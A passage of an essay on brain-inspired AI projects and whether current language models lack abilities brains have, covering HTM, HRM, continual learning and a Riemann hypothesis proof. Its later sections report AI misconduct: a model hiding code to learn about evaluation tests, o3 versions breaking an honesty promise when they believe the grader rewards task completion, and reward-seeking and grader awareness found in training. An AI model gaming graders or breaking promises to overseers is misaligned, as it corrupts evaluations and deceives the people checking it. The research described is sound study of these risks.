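Jeff Hawkins, the founder of the handheld computer company Palm, started instead with a theory of what the cortex computes. In his 2004 book *On Intelligence*, he argued that the whole cortex runs one algorithm, which stores sequences and predicts what comes next, and that engineers could build intelligent machines by copying it. He co-founded Numenta in 2005 to do so.

Numenta called its method hierarchical temporal memory (HTM). In the version it settled on around 2010, cells are arranged in columns, and all the cells in a column respond to the same input. Each cell also detects patterns in the activity just before the input, and detecting one makes it ready to fire. When the input arrives, the ready cells fire first and silence the rest of their column. Suppose the network has seen the sequences A-B-C and X-B-D. B activates the same columns in both, but different cells within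 them depending on whether A or X came first, so the network can predict C after A-B and D after X-B. If no cell in a column was ready, the whole column fires, which marks the input as unexpected. The network learns continuously, changing its connections by a local rule like Hebb's rather than by backpropagation.

Numenta tested HTM on detecting anomalies, which can reveal faults in machinery or web servers. In a 2017 comparison on the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, a set of data streams containing unusual events, HTM scored 70.1 out of 100, the next-best method scored 69.9, and a method from Twitter scored 47.1. Numenta had designed the benchmark, and other researchers later criticised some of its labels. In another test, HTM predicted demand for New York taxis about as well as a conventional recurrent network. HTM was therefore competitive on small streams of numbers, but it produced nothing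 comparable in image recognition or language, where deep learning was advancing fastest.

Hawkins's second theory, the Thousand Brains theory, holds that each column of the cortex learns complete models of objects by recording which features it senses at which locations, and that columns vote on what they are sensing. When several fingers touch a cup, one may feel the rim and another the handle, and together they identify the cup faster than one finger could. An open-source project that received at least $2.69 million from the Gates Foundation turned the theory into a program called Monty. The project separated from Numenta in 2025, and that year its researchers reported that Monty could recognise 77 simulated household objects and their orientations, learn from few views, and add new objects without forgetting old ones. These abilities are difficult to achieve with deep networks, but 77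 objects in a simulator is a small test for a theory of the whole cortex. Numenta had meanwhile begun selling software that speeds up conventional language models.

### Vicarious

Dileep George, another co-founder of Numenta, left to start Vicarious with Scott Phoenix in 2010. They wanted to build human-level AI through work on vision, and raised about $250 million from investors including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos.

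Their main published result was the Recursive Cortical Network of 2017, which had several features modelled on the visual cortex. It represents an object's outline separately from its surface. Connections between neighbouring detectors keep the outline continuous, and when two objects overlap, feedback from later stages determines which one an edge belongs to. These features suit CAPTCHAs, the distorted strings of letters that websites displayed to keep programs out. The network read 66.6% of Google's reCAPTCHAs and 57.4% of Yahoo's. Researchers at the time considered a CAPTCHA broken if a program could read 1%.

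Google had reported in 2014 that a deep network could read 99.8% of the hardest reCAPTCHAs, so the Vicarious network's accuracy alone was not a breakthrough. Its advantage was that it needed much less data. In a standard test of reading text in photographs, it beat the previous best system by 1.9 percentage points after training on 1,406 images, while that system had used 7.9 million. It also handled change better. Vicarious trained an ordinary deep network on 79,000 different CAPTCHA strings until it read 89.9% of new ones. When the researchers then spaced the letters 25% further apart, which a person would hardly notice, the deep network's accuracy fell to 7%.

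Vicarious's theory passed a fair test, but only on letters, whose outlines are unusually clean. The company never showed similar results on ordinary photographs, and it moved into software for industrial robots. In 2022 Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic bought it for a reported $100 million, less than half of what investors had put in. George and some of the researchers joined DeepMind.

### Whether an untested theory counts as a failure

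A supporter of Hawkins could say that HTM hasn't failed, because nobody has tried it with the data and computing power that deep learning gets. Chance and colleagues lend this some support when they write that AI researchers lose interest in an idea from neuroscience unless it soon does well on an accepted benchmark, citing the long wait before convolutional networks caught on. An impatient observer in 2005 might have dismissed those networks too.

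However, convolutional networks were already reading cheques for banks in the 1990s, and they improved with more data and faster computers. Numenta released its code in 2013, so anyone could have tested whether HTM did too, though its scattered connections run poorly on graphics processors, which would have discouraged people from trying. The lack of a large-scale success is therefore some evidence against HTM as an engineering method, but much weaker evidence than a failed large experiment would be.

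### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

A more recent project let researchers measure what the brain analogy contributed. In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, released a small puzzle-solving network. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025, *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*) based its design on the observation that activity in higher areas of the cortex changes slowly and guides faster activity in lower areas, so the model (HRM) has a slow module for abstract planning and a fast one for detailed computation.

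Each module is a four-layer transformer with its own state, a large set of numbers that it keeps revising. If x is the puzzle, z_L the fast state and z_H the slow one, the updates are

z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x)

z_H ← f_H(z_L + z_H)

The modules work in a loop:

1. The fast module updates its state twice while the slow state stays fixed.
2. The slow module updates its state once, using the result.
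3. Both steps happen again, and the model reads an answer from the slow state.
4. The model starts another pass from the states it has reached, up to 16 times. During training, the program corrects the weights after every pass, and a learned signal can end the process early.

The fourth step is the outer loop. With 16 passes, the puzzle goes through 4 × 3 × 2 × 16 = 384 layers of processing, although the model stores only eight layers of weights.

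HRM has 27 million weights and trained on about 1,000 examples for each kind of puzzle. Its best-known result was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees two or three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. HRM solved 40.3% of the public test puzzles, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini, a far larger language model. It solved 5.0% of the puzzles on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

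Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with real brains, using the participation ratio, which measures how many independent directions a network's activity varies in. If the activity varies equally in ten directions, the ratio is 10. After training, it was about 90 for HRM's slow module and 30 for its fast one, a threefold difference. In the mouse cortex, the ratio is about 2.25 times as high in higher areas as in lower ones. The two modules had almost the same ratio in an untrained copy of HRM, so training produced the difference. But the evidence, which Wang and colleagues describe as correlational, doesn't show that HRM solves puzzles because of this difference.

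### What produced the score

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested HRM on puzzles that are not public. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32% on ARC-AGI-1, which it calls impressive for such a small model, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then changed one part of the system at a time.

The original paper compared HRM with an ordinary transformer of the same size, which solved only 21% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. But HRM differed from that transformer both in having a fast and a slow module and in making repeated passes. When ARC Prize put an ordinary transformer inside HRM's outer loop, it scored within about 5 percentage points of HRM. Even that gap may not be due to the two modules, because HRM used more computation.

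The outer loop made a much larger difference. Refining the first answer once raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from refinement during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but given only one at test time still scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

ARC Prize also found that HRM isn't given a puzzle's example grids when it answers. It receives only the new grid and a label identifying the puzzle, so it must already have learned the rule from that puzzle's examples during training. It can't attempt a puzzle whose label wasn't in its training data. When ARC Prize trained it only on examples from the test puzzles, leaving out 560 other puzzles, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full version. A language model has to work out the rule from examples in its prompt, without changing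 its weights, so HRM's score isn't directly comparable with o3-mini's.

At most, neuroscience led Sapient back to a method for the outer loop that engineers already had. Wang and colleagues relate the loop's repeated corrections to brain rhythms that control when learning occurs, and its early stopping to people's switching between automatic and deliberate thought, so a defender of the analogy could credit neuroscience with the loop as well. But ARC Prize notes that the Universal Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, had already combined a refinement loop with learned stopping.

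### The same method without the biology

In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung removed the biological reasoning and most of the complexity. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, describes the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has a single two-layer network and at most a quarter of HRM's weights on most of the tests. The paper gives these scores, in per cent:

| Test | Transformer, one pass (27 million weights) | HRM (27 million) | TRM (5 to 7 million) |
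|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 21.0 | 40.3 | 44.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| Very hard Sudokus | 0.0 | 55.0 | 87.4 |
| Shortest paths in mazes | 0.0 | 74.5 | 85.3 |

The largest improvement came from removing a shortcut in HRM's training that had been justified partly by biology. The training program works backwards through only the last two of the six updates in a pass. Wang and colleagues defended this partly by arguing that a brain is unlikely to store a full history of its activity, and partly with a theorem that applies once the states have stopped changing, but Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that HRM's states were still changing. Replacing the shortcut with backpropagation through a full cycle of updates raised the share of Sudokus TRM solved from 56.5% to 87.4%. Using one network for both jobs instead of two accounted for another 5 points.

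TRM does keep two states, but Jolicoeur-Martineau explains them without a hierarchy. One holds the current answer and the other the working that led to it. A version with a single state solved 71.9% of the Sudokus, and a version with seven solved 77.6%. TRM won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards, but it shares some of HRM's limits. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found that much of its score depends on solving many altered copies of each puzzle and taking a vote. The best language models of the time also did better on ARC-AGI-1, where Grok 4 scored 66.7%.

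Later studies mostly agree that repetition matters more than hierarchy. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) removed the slow module, doubled the depth of the fast one, and got similar results. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) compared shared and separate modules with equal numbers of weights and found that neither was better on every task. Their own model, with 13.6 million weights and one shared module, reached 59.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

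The modules don't perform their intended roles either. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) disrupted each state of a trained HRM to see what that state did. In Sudoku, the slow state held the developing solution, but in mazes the fast state held most of the unfinished path and the slow state mattered mainly at the end.

Something of the original observation may survive. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, built a model with one state of 512 channels, each of which changes at its own fixed rate a:

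s ← (1 − a)s + a × (new output)

A channel with a = 1 replaces its old value completely, while one with a = 1/49 keeps 98% of it. The model's answer comes only from the slower half. It solved 91.2% of the Sudokus, compared with 81.9% when every channel changed at the same rate, and scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. Glass and colleagues think the mixture of speeds helps by discouraging the network from memorising its training puzzles, which has little to do with planning. Engineers had also built networks with several speeds long before HRM.

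### From puzzles to language, and the new laboratories

Sapient has since applied its design to language, with results more favourable to separate modules. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a billion weights on 40 billion distinct word fragments for about $1,500. It scored 60.7% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 56.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Several open models with 2 to 7 billion weights, trained on roughly 100 to 900 times as much text, had similar or lower scores.

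Most of the gain came from how Sapient trained the model. An ordinary transformer trained with the same amount of computation scored 40.6% on MMLU. When the researchers trained it only to produce answers, and let it read each question as a whole instead of from left to right, it scored 53.2%. Switching to HRM's architecture added the remaining 7.6 points, and added 7.8 points on MATH. HRM also did better than a transformer that repeats its layers, and a TRM-style model with shared modules was unstable at this size. The fast and slow modules may therefore help more with language than with puzzles.

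The saving in data is partly due to how the data is counted. Much larger language models wrote some of the training text, including many of the worked mathematics solutions, and the count leaves out the data used to train those models. HRM-Text is also tiny by 2026 standards. Other developers have adopted the architecture for *Mimir* (2026), but that model also has under 2 billion weights. Nobody has yet shown that the advantage persists at the size of a leading LLM.

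Investors have put far more money into other alternatives. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to build AI around learned models of the world. Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million in January 2026 to find ways of training AI on much less data, and its founders cite the brain as proof that this is possible.

V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and his colleagues at Meta released in June 2025, was an early test of his approach. It was trained on over a million hours of video to predict missing parts, using its own internal description of a scene instead of individual pixels. After training on a further 62 hours of robot recordings, it could control robot arms in laboratories it had never seen, and it picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80% of attempts. The robot stage needed very little data, but a million hours is more than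 a century of continuous viewing, far more than a child could watch. The researchers supplied a picture of the goal, and the system planned its movements by comparing predicted outcomes with that picture. The experiment therefore tested the world model in LeCun's 2022 design, but not the hard-wired costs meant to act as innate drives.

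## Whether the AI systems of 2026 lack something that brains have

Investors in AMI Labs and Flapping Airplanes are betting that LLMs lack something important, and Byrnes's forecast depends on the same belief. If LLMs can already do everything an AGI must do, or will after more of the usual training, nobody needs the cortex's learning algorithm to build one. Critics mostly say that LLMs can't learn on the job, need too much data, can't run long projects unaided and can't discover anything beyond their training data. LLMs also lack the brain's innate drives, though it is less obvious that an AGI needs those.

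### Learning on the job

Continual learning is lasting learning that happens while a system is in use. A new employee who is corrected for sending an invoice to the wrong department will probably still remember the correction next month. An LLM can follow the same correction while it is in the model's context, the text the model is working from, but the correction doesn't change the model's weights. In a new conversation, the model may repeat the mistake unless a person or program adds the correction to the context again.

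Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure this in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) by scoring models on ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing long-term memories. The zero is partly a matter of definition, because the paper treats searching saved material as a way to cover up the lack of memory.

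Continuing to train a model tends to damage what it already knows. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a small language model new facts and then tested it on older ones. Its score on the older questions fell by 89% after ordinary training and by 71% after a popular method that trains a small set of added weights. They then used a model with many memory slots and updated only the slots that the new facts activated unusually strongly. This model learned the new facts equally well, and its score on the older questions fell by only 11%. The experiment tested isolated facts in a small model, but it shows that a network can keep learning by backpropagation with much less forgetting.

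A system that learns while in use also has to work out what to learn. Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT rewarded a model for writing study notes that helped it learn when it trained on them. After training on its notes about a passage, the model answered 47% of questions about the passage from memory, compared with about 33% after training on the passage alone. But when it studied one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

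Developers usually work around the problem with longer contexts and files in which the model keeps notes. Patel objected in 2025 that this is like teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then writing down advice for the next student, who has never held the instrument. That is a good argument about skills that people can't put into words. It applies less well to office work, because an LLM starts a job with most of the general skills, and its notes need only cover what is specific to that workplace.

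The evidence for this gap is stronger than for the others. But the researchers who have narrowed it used ordinary deep learning, so the gap gives little reason to think that AI needs the cortex's algorithm.

### Learning from little data

A learner is data-efficient if it reaches a given level of skill with little experience. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text, estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, which comes to less than 100 million by the age of 13. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion word fragments. At three-quarters of a word per fragment, that is 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times as many as a child hears by 13.

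Language models train on far more text than a child hears, partly because companies have had plenty of text and little reason to use less. In 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford studied how well a model can do when text is scarce but computation isn't. They used larger models, repeated the text many times, put a much stronger penalty on large weights and averaged the predictions of several models. Together, these steps matched the standard recipe's performance with about a fifth of the text. But even Sapient's HRM-Text trained on about 300 times as much text as a child hears.

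Researchers disagree about whether counting words is fair. LeCun points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

At roughly four bytes per fragment, Qwen3's training text is about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes, so by this measure the child and the model have had similar amounts of data. But most of what the eye sends each second repeats what it sent the second before. And children born blind learn to speak with at most a modest delay, so vision can't be the main reason children need so few words.

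A better objection is that an LLM learns much more than a child does. Its training covers dozens of languages, organic chemistry and case law, and nobody knows how much text it would need to learn only what a 13-year-old knows. A trained LLM can also pick up a new task from a few examples in its context. An adult learning a new card game relies on decades of experience too, so one could argue that a person should be compared with the trained model rather than the untrained one.

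LLMs still need a lot of data to reliably learn a new fact in their weights. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to make models believe that one group of people preferred a certain style of code and another group preferred the opposite. A person would probably need only one memo to learn this. The researchers trained each model on about 9,000 invented documents, or 20 million word fragments, which is at least two years' worth of the speech a child hears, and the models still often failed to recall the new beliefs in some tasks. A true fact might take much less text, because the researchers were implanting false and often implausible beliefs and didn't look for the smallest amount that would work.

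The gap is real, though smaller than the ratio of 270,000 implies. It matters most for work that nobody has written about and that developers can't turn into a practice exercise.

### Long projects without human help

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's autonomy by its "time horizon", the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time skilled people take. METR times them on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the model's chance of success at each length. In March 2025 METR put the best model's time horizon at about an hour and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In February 2026 it put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours. The margin of error was wide, from 6 to 98 hours, because the test contained few tasks that long.

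Cheating makes these scores harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues report that when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests it would face. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

Byrnes's test, founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help, requires much more, and no AI is known to have passed it. A founder who works 2,000 hours a year for five years puts in 10,000 hours, which is between nine and ten doublings from a horizon of 14.5 hours. If the horizon doubles every seven months, that would take about five and a half years. If it doubles every four months, as METR found for recent models, it would take a little over three. These estimates are very rough, because most of METR's tasks have a clear goal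 and a computer can score them. Building a company has neither advantage, and it takes the work of many people besides the founder.

Anthropic ran a far smaller test in 2025, when it let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude found suppliers for unusual requests, but it sold metal cubes at a loss, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and lost money overall. By December, newer models with better tools were mostly making a profit, although employees could still talk them into bad deals.

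The billion-dollar test has two weaknesses as a measure of what LLMs lack. Almost no human could pass it alone, and most employees have a manager who sets their tasks and keeps the larger project on track, so an AI could fail the test and still do most jobs. The test is also slow, because even the best human founders usually need several years to reach that revenue. A model released in the autumn of 2026 couldn't have passed by December, however capable it was.

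Byrnes describes the difference more usefully by considering how an AI would learn a new business. He expects that developers who want an LLM to run a restaurant will collect emails and files from successful restaurateurs, or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. Human owners need neither. On this account, autonomy depends on continual learning. Someone who expects LLMs to succeed can answer that needing a simulated restaurant makes little practical difference if AI builds it. Byrnes replies that such projects may be slow, expensive or impossible, because the necessary data may not exist.

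Mathematics provides a better example of what LLMs can do with little help. *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) summarises OpenAI's account of how it solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Groups of AI agents, running on an internal model, explored different versions of the problem, and the group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. The search made use of an intermediate result about a simpler set of equations, and OpenAI's coding system, Codex, combined what the groups had learned. The agents had a proposed solution after 88 hours and needed 17 more to write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs.

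The successful group alone did about 880,000 hours of work by individual agents, or about a century, in less than four days, so the project was very large but short. The agents could also work in parallel, whereas a company often has to wait weeks to see how customers respond before deciding what to do next. It is also uncertain how independent the work was. Shepherd reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster publicly questioned whether his and Levent Alpöge's private sessions with Codex had informed OpenAI's result.

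### Discovery beyond the training data

An AI discovers something, in the sense used here, when it produces a correct and important result that nobody had written down. In 2025 Byrnes argued that LLMs get almost all their power from imitating human text, which naturally limits them to existing human knowledge. In June of that year he used the Riemann hypothesis as his example of a hidden answer, and Alpöge and Claude proved it seventeen months later.

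The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the function's interesting zeros (inputs at which the function equals zero) lie on a line down the middle of a certain strip. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a weaker statement that these zeros all lie at least some fixed distance from the strip's edges.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had tried to prove the full hypothesis and failed, but had found a new result about prime numbers along the way. The paper names Claude as its author and credits it with the argument and the checking. A person, Jarred Sumner, posed the problem and guided the investigation. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution than it had been a week before.

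On 6 October OpenAI released 377 mathematical results. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that almost all of them came from giving a model a simple prompt, and that they included two different proofs of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes how human experts have since worked through one proof and explained it.

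Alpöge's timeline of the full proof covers 41 days, from an OpenAI announcement about a mathematical tool called the Stepanov determinant to a proof of a more general statement on 16 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. He had the idea of combining two quite different methods, one of them very new, that had worked together in a simplified setting. He then found the right place in the full problem to try the combination. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me", and its suggestions amazed him tens of times.

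He gives one example. Decades ago the mathematician Sergei Stepanov found a way to prove an analogue of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. His method relies on multiplicity, meaning how many times a polynomial has the same root, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Drawing on ideas from the simplified setting, Alpöge and Claude tried to imitate multiplicity with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude contributed the length of the chain, suggesting √X for a sum over the numbers up to X. This was hardly a routine calculation, since Alpöge expected the suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

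*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that the people who checked the proof also used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem it proves is the standard statement of the hypothesis. They needed this check because a flawless proof of a slightly different statement would have been worthless.

### How much the proof counts against Byrnes

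An LLM did this, so imitation followed by further training doesn't limit a model to what people already know. Byrnes's ceiling was wrong, at least for mathematics. One probable reason is that a computer can check proofs, and so can reward a model for correct work that no human has done.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, writes that current AI couldn't have done it alone, and that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed a mathematician to guide the process. He is right that a mathematician guided the proof, but nobody has published a serious attempt to get the same result without an expert, so his claim about what AI couldn't do is a guess. The earlier attempts give only a rough comparison. Claude failed in August under someone else's guidance, while OpenAI's model proved the weaker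 statement with almost no guidance. By November, Alpöge could build on the October results, and Claude may have improved, so one can't attribute the whole difference to him.

It is also unclear how new an idea has to be to count as a discovery. One number theorist, quoted by Quanta Magazine, said the proof contains basically all the number theory of the last 50 years. An LLM has read far more mathematics than any person, and much of its advantage may come from combining known methods that no one person knows all of. But human mathematicians also make most of their discoveries by combining known methods, and Alpöge already knew roughly which two to combine when Claude's suggestions surprised him.

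Mowshowitz reports that a week before the proof, forecasts on Metaculus put the date at around 2035, and in July they had put it in the 2040s, though many of the site's users don't keep their forecasts up to date. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, who thinks the same methods should make AI very good at anything with a definite test. If so, the remaining gap is in work without a reliable test, which includes much of running a company. People also still choose most of the problems. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers set the agenda, supply the first strategies and have to interpret the results.

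The proof still supports the argument that Byrnes originally used the hypothesis to make. It shows that a long-hidden answer can appear within weeks of a promising new idea, and a far better learning algorithm could be hidden in the same way. But the proof weakens his reason for thinking that LLMs won't be the ones to find it.

Two weeks after the proof, Byrnes (2026) repeated in *My AGI safety research* that the cortex's learning algorithm is different from that of LLMs and more powerful, as he had written in the previous edition in December 2025. The proof doesn't contradict this view, because the view was never that LLMs are bad at mathematics. But it has become harder to test. A claim that LLMs lack a particular ability is refuted if a later model has it. The claim that a better algorithm exists doesn't by itself imply anything specific about what LLMs will still be unable to do in 2028,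 and the most definite prediction Byrnes has attached to it is the company test.

### Where a language model's goals come from

An animal's drives give it goals before it has learned anything, whereas an LLM gets its goals in stages. In pretraining, the network is trained only to predict text. People write to persuade, comfort, sell and deceive, so a network that predicts their writing has to represent all these aims, but nothing in pretraining makes it adopt any one of them consistently. Developers then train it on examples of a helpful assistant, and it learns to write as that character would.

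Reinforcement learning changes the model according to the results of its own attempts. In a common version, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program called a grader gives each one a reward r. If p is the probability that the model gave to an answer, and r̄ is the average reward of the group, each weight changes like this:

w ← w + η(r − r̄) ∂(log p)/∂w

Suppose a model writes eight answers and two are correct. Each correct answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0, so the average reward is 0.25. The training program makes each correct answer more likely, with a strength of 0.75, and each wrong one less likely, with a strength of 0.25.

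Researchers disagree about how much of a model's behaviour comes from the second stage of training. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem. With a single attempt, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the same models without it. With hundreds of attempts, the models without it solved more problems, which suggests that reinforcement learning had mostly made the models more likely to give good answers they could already produce. But Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with reinforcement learning for longer and on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts the original had.

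Observers cannot always tell from behaviour alone which stage of training produced a tendency. Anthropic reports that in August Claude offered to write up its result as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Claude might have learned this from mathematicians' writing, or developers might have rewarded similar caution.

Unlike either stage, Byrnes's steering subsystem never stops. It scores each thought as it occurs, taking account of the body's current needs. The salt-deprived rats ran to the lever they had avoided because a drive had changed, without any new reward to teach them. An LLM in use has no grader, and the rewards from its training affect it only through its weights. If its developers changed the grader after training, the model would behave as before until they trained it again.

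### Models that aim at the grader

Reinforcement learning could nevertheless give an LLM something like a drive, if the model learned to aim at reward itself. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can earn high rewards without seeking them in this sense, just as a dog can learn to sit without knowing how its owner decides when to give it a biscuit.

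Reward-seeking is hard to detect because developers try to reward what they want. As long as they succeed, a model that aims to please the grader behaves just like one that aims to do what they intended. Højmark and colleagues therefore separated the two by changing what models believed:

1. They took two copies of a model. They trained one on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one way of writing code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed.
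2. They gave both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences.
3. They measured how often each copy wrote in the first style. If the copies consistently sided with the grader, the model was seeking reward.

The documents described what each group preferred but never how AI models behave, so the models couldn't just imitate an example. The researchers also repeated the experiment with other pairs of authorities, including OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. They needed conflicting preferences because an earlier version, which gave each copy only one authority's view, had failed. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favored a certain style and inferred that the leadership did too. With conflicting preferences, the method correctly identified which authority each of three specially trained models had learned to please.

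They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, on average over 14 sets of coding tasks. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities, so the trend doesn't just reflect a growing tendency to act on anything in the documents.

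The most striking test used honesty instead of coding style. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it did so:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 |

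The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 for the late version.

The late version already broke its promise at about the 87% rate in the table before it read any documents, so telling it that the grader wanted task completion hardly changed its behaviour. Telling it that the grader wanted honesty made it much more honest. This pattern fits the idea that the model already expected graders to reward finished tasks. But both sets of documents also discuss honesty, which may have made the model more honest whatever they said about the grader. These versions of o3 also had no safety training, unlike the models that companies release.

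Training another model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points after other researchers had trained it to cheat.

Højmark and colleagues also collect signs of the same thing in other companies' models. Anthropic found internal activity that suggested awareness of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled from Claude Opus 4.8. In some of these episodes, neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward, which is better evidence that the representation helped control what the model did.

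### Whether more reinforcement learning leads towards the brain's design

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, published on 3 December 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for why traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that making training more varied without using more computation favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

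A simple calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 practice attempts, divided evenly among ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn reward in at most 1,000 attempts, while a habit of working out what the grader will reward can earn it in all 10,000. With a hundred kinds of task, each trick can earn reward in at most 100 attempts, so the general habit's advantage grows from tenfold to a hundredfold. Other general habits, such as reading the instructions carefully, gain in the same way, so greater variety won't necessarily make reward-seeking dominant.

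If the prediction is right, reward will have more influence on what LLMs do as companies train them on more kinds of work. In that respect, LLMs would become more like the learner with drives that Byrnes describes. However, they would still fail his rough test for brain-like AI, which is whether a system uses actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. The training method in the example above has no critic, because it compares each answer with the average of its group instead of learning to predict reward.

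A reward-seeking LLM would also be motivated differently from an animal. It has learned about graders, largely from text and practice, and acts on what it believes about them. Højmark and colleagues changed their models' behaviour by changing those beliefs, without giving the models any rewards. A rat's drives, such as its appetite for salt, influence it directly and don't depend on beliefs about its hypothalamus or brainstem. A reward-seeking LLM is more like a student who studies whatever will be in the exam, and it might lose interest in the task if it believed that nobody was grading it.

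The resemblance would become closer if reward kept changing the weights while people used the model. Cursor, a company that makes a program for writing code, described a commercial system of this kind in September 2025. Its model suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types. A suggestion that the programmer accepts earns 0.75, one that the programmer rejects earns −0.25, and making no suggestion earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

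0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best to speak up only when p is above a quarter. Cursor retrained the model on users' responses and could release a new version every couple of hours. One resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% higher proportion of them.

Cursor's engineers wrote a fixed reward function that keeps shaping the model for as long as people use the product. But all the users train one shared model, so it learns what programmers in general accept and nothing lasting about any one of them. It also has a single, very narrow reward, whereas an animal has many that depend on the state of its body. The engineers arrived at this design because they had millions of users and a simple way to score each suggestion, and they didn't need a theory of the hypothalamus to build it.

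## What the past record can and cannot predict

Conventional deep learning has produced nearly all of AI's progress since 2012, while the projects that copied the brain most closely have contributed little. Many people who expect LLMs to lead to AGI take this as evidence that a brain-like design won't. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the known cases represent everything researchers tried, and on what record we would expect if each position were true.

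### A small and biased sample

There are few cases to count. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander lists six landmarks on the road to modern LLMs: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer perceptrons in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human preferences in 2022, and reasoning at length before answering in 2024. Only neural networks clearly came from research on the brain. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance that the next case will be of a certain kind, when k of the n cases so far have been:

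(k + 1) / (n + 2)

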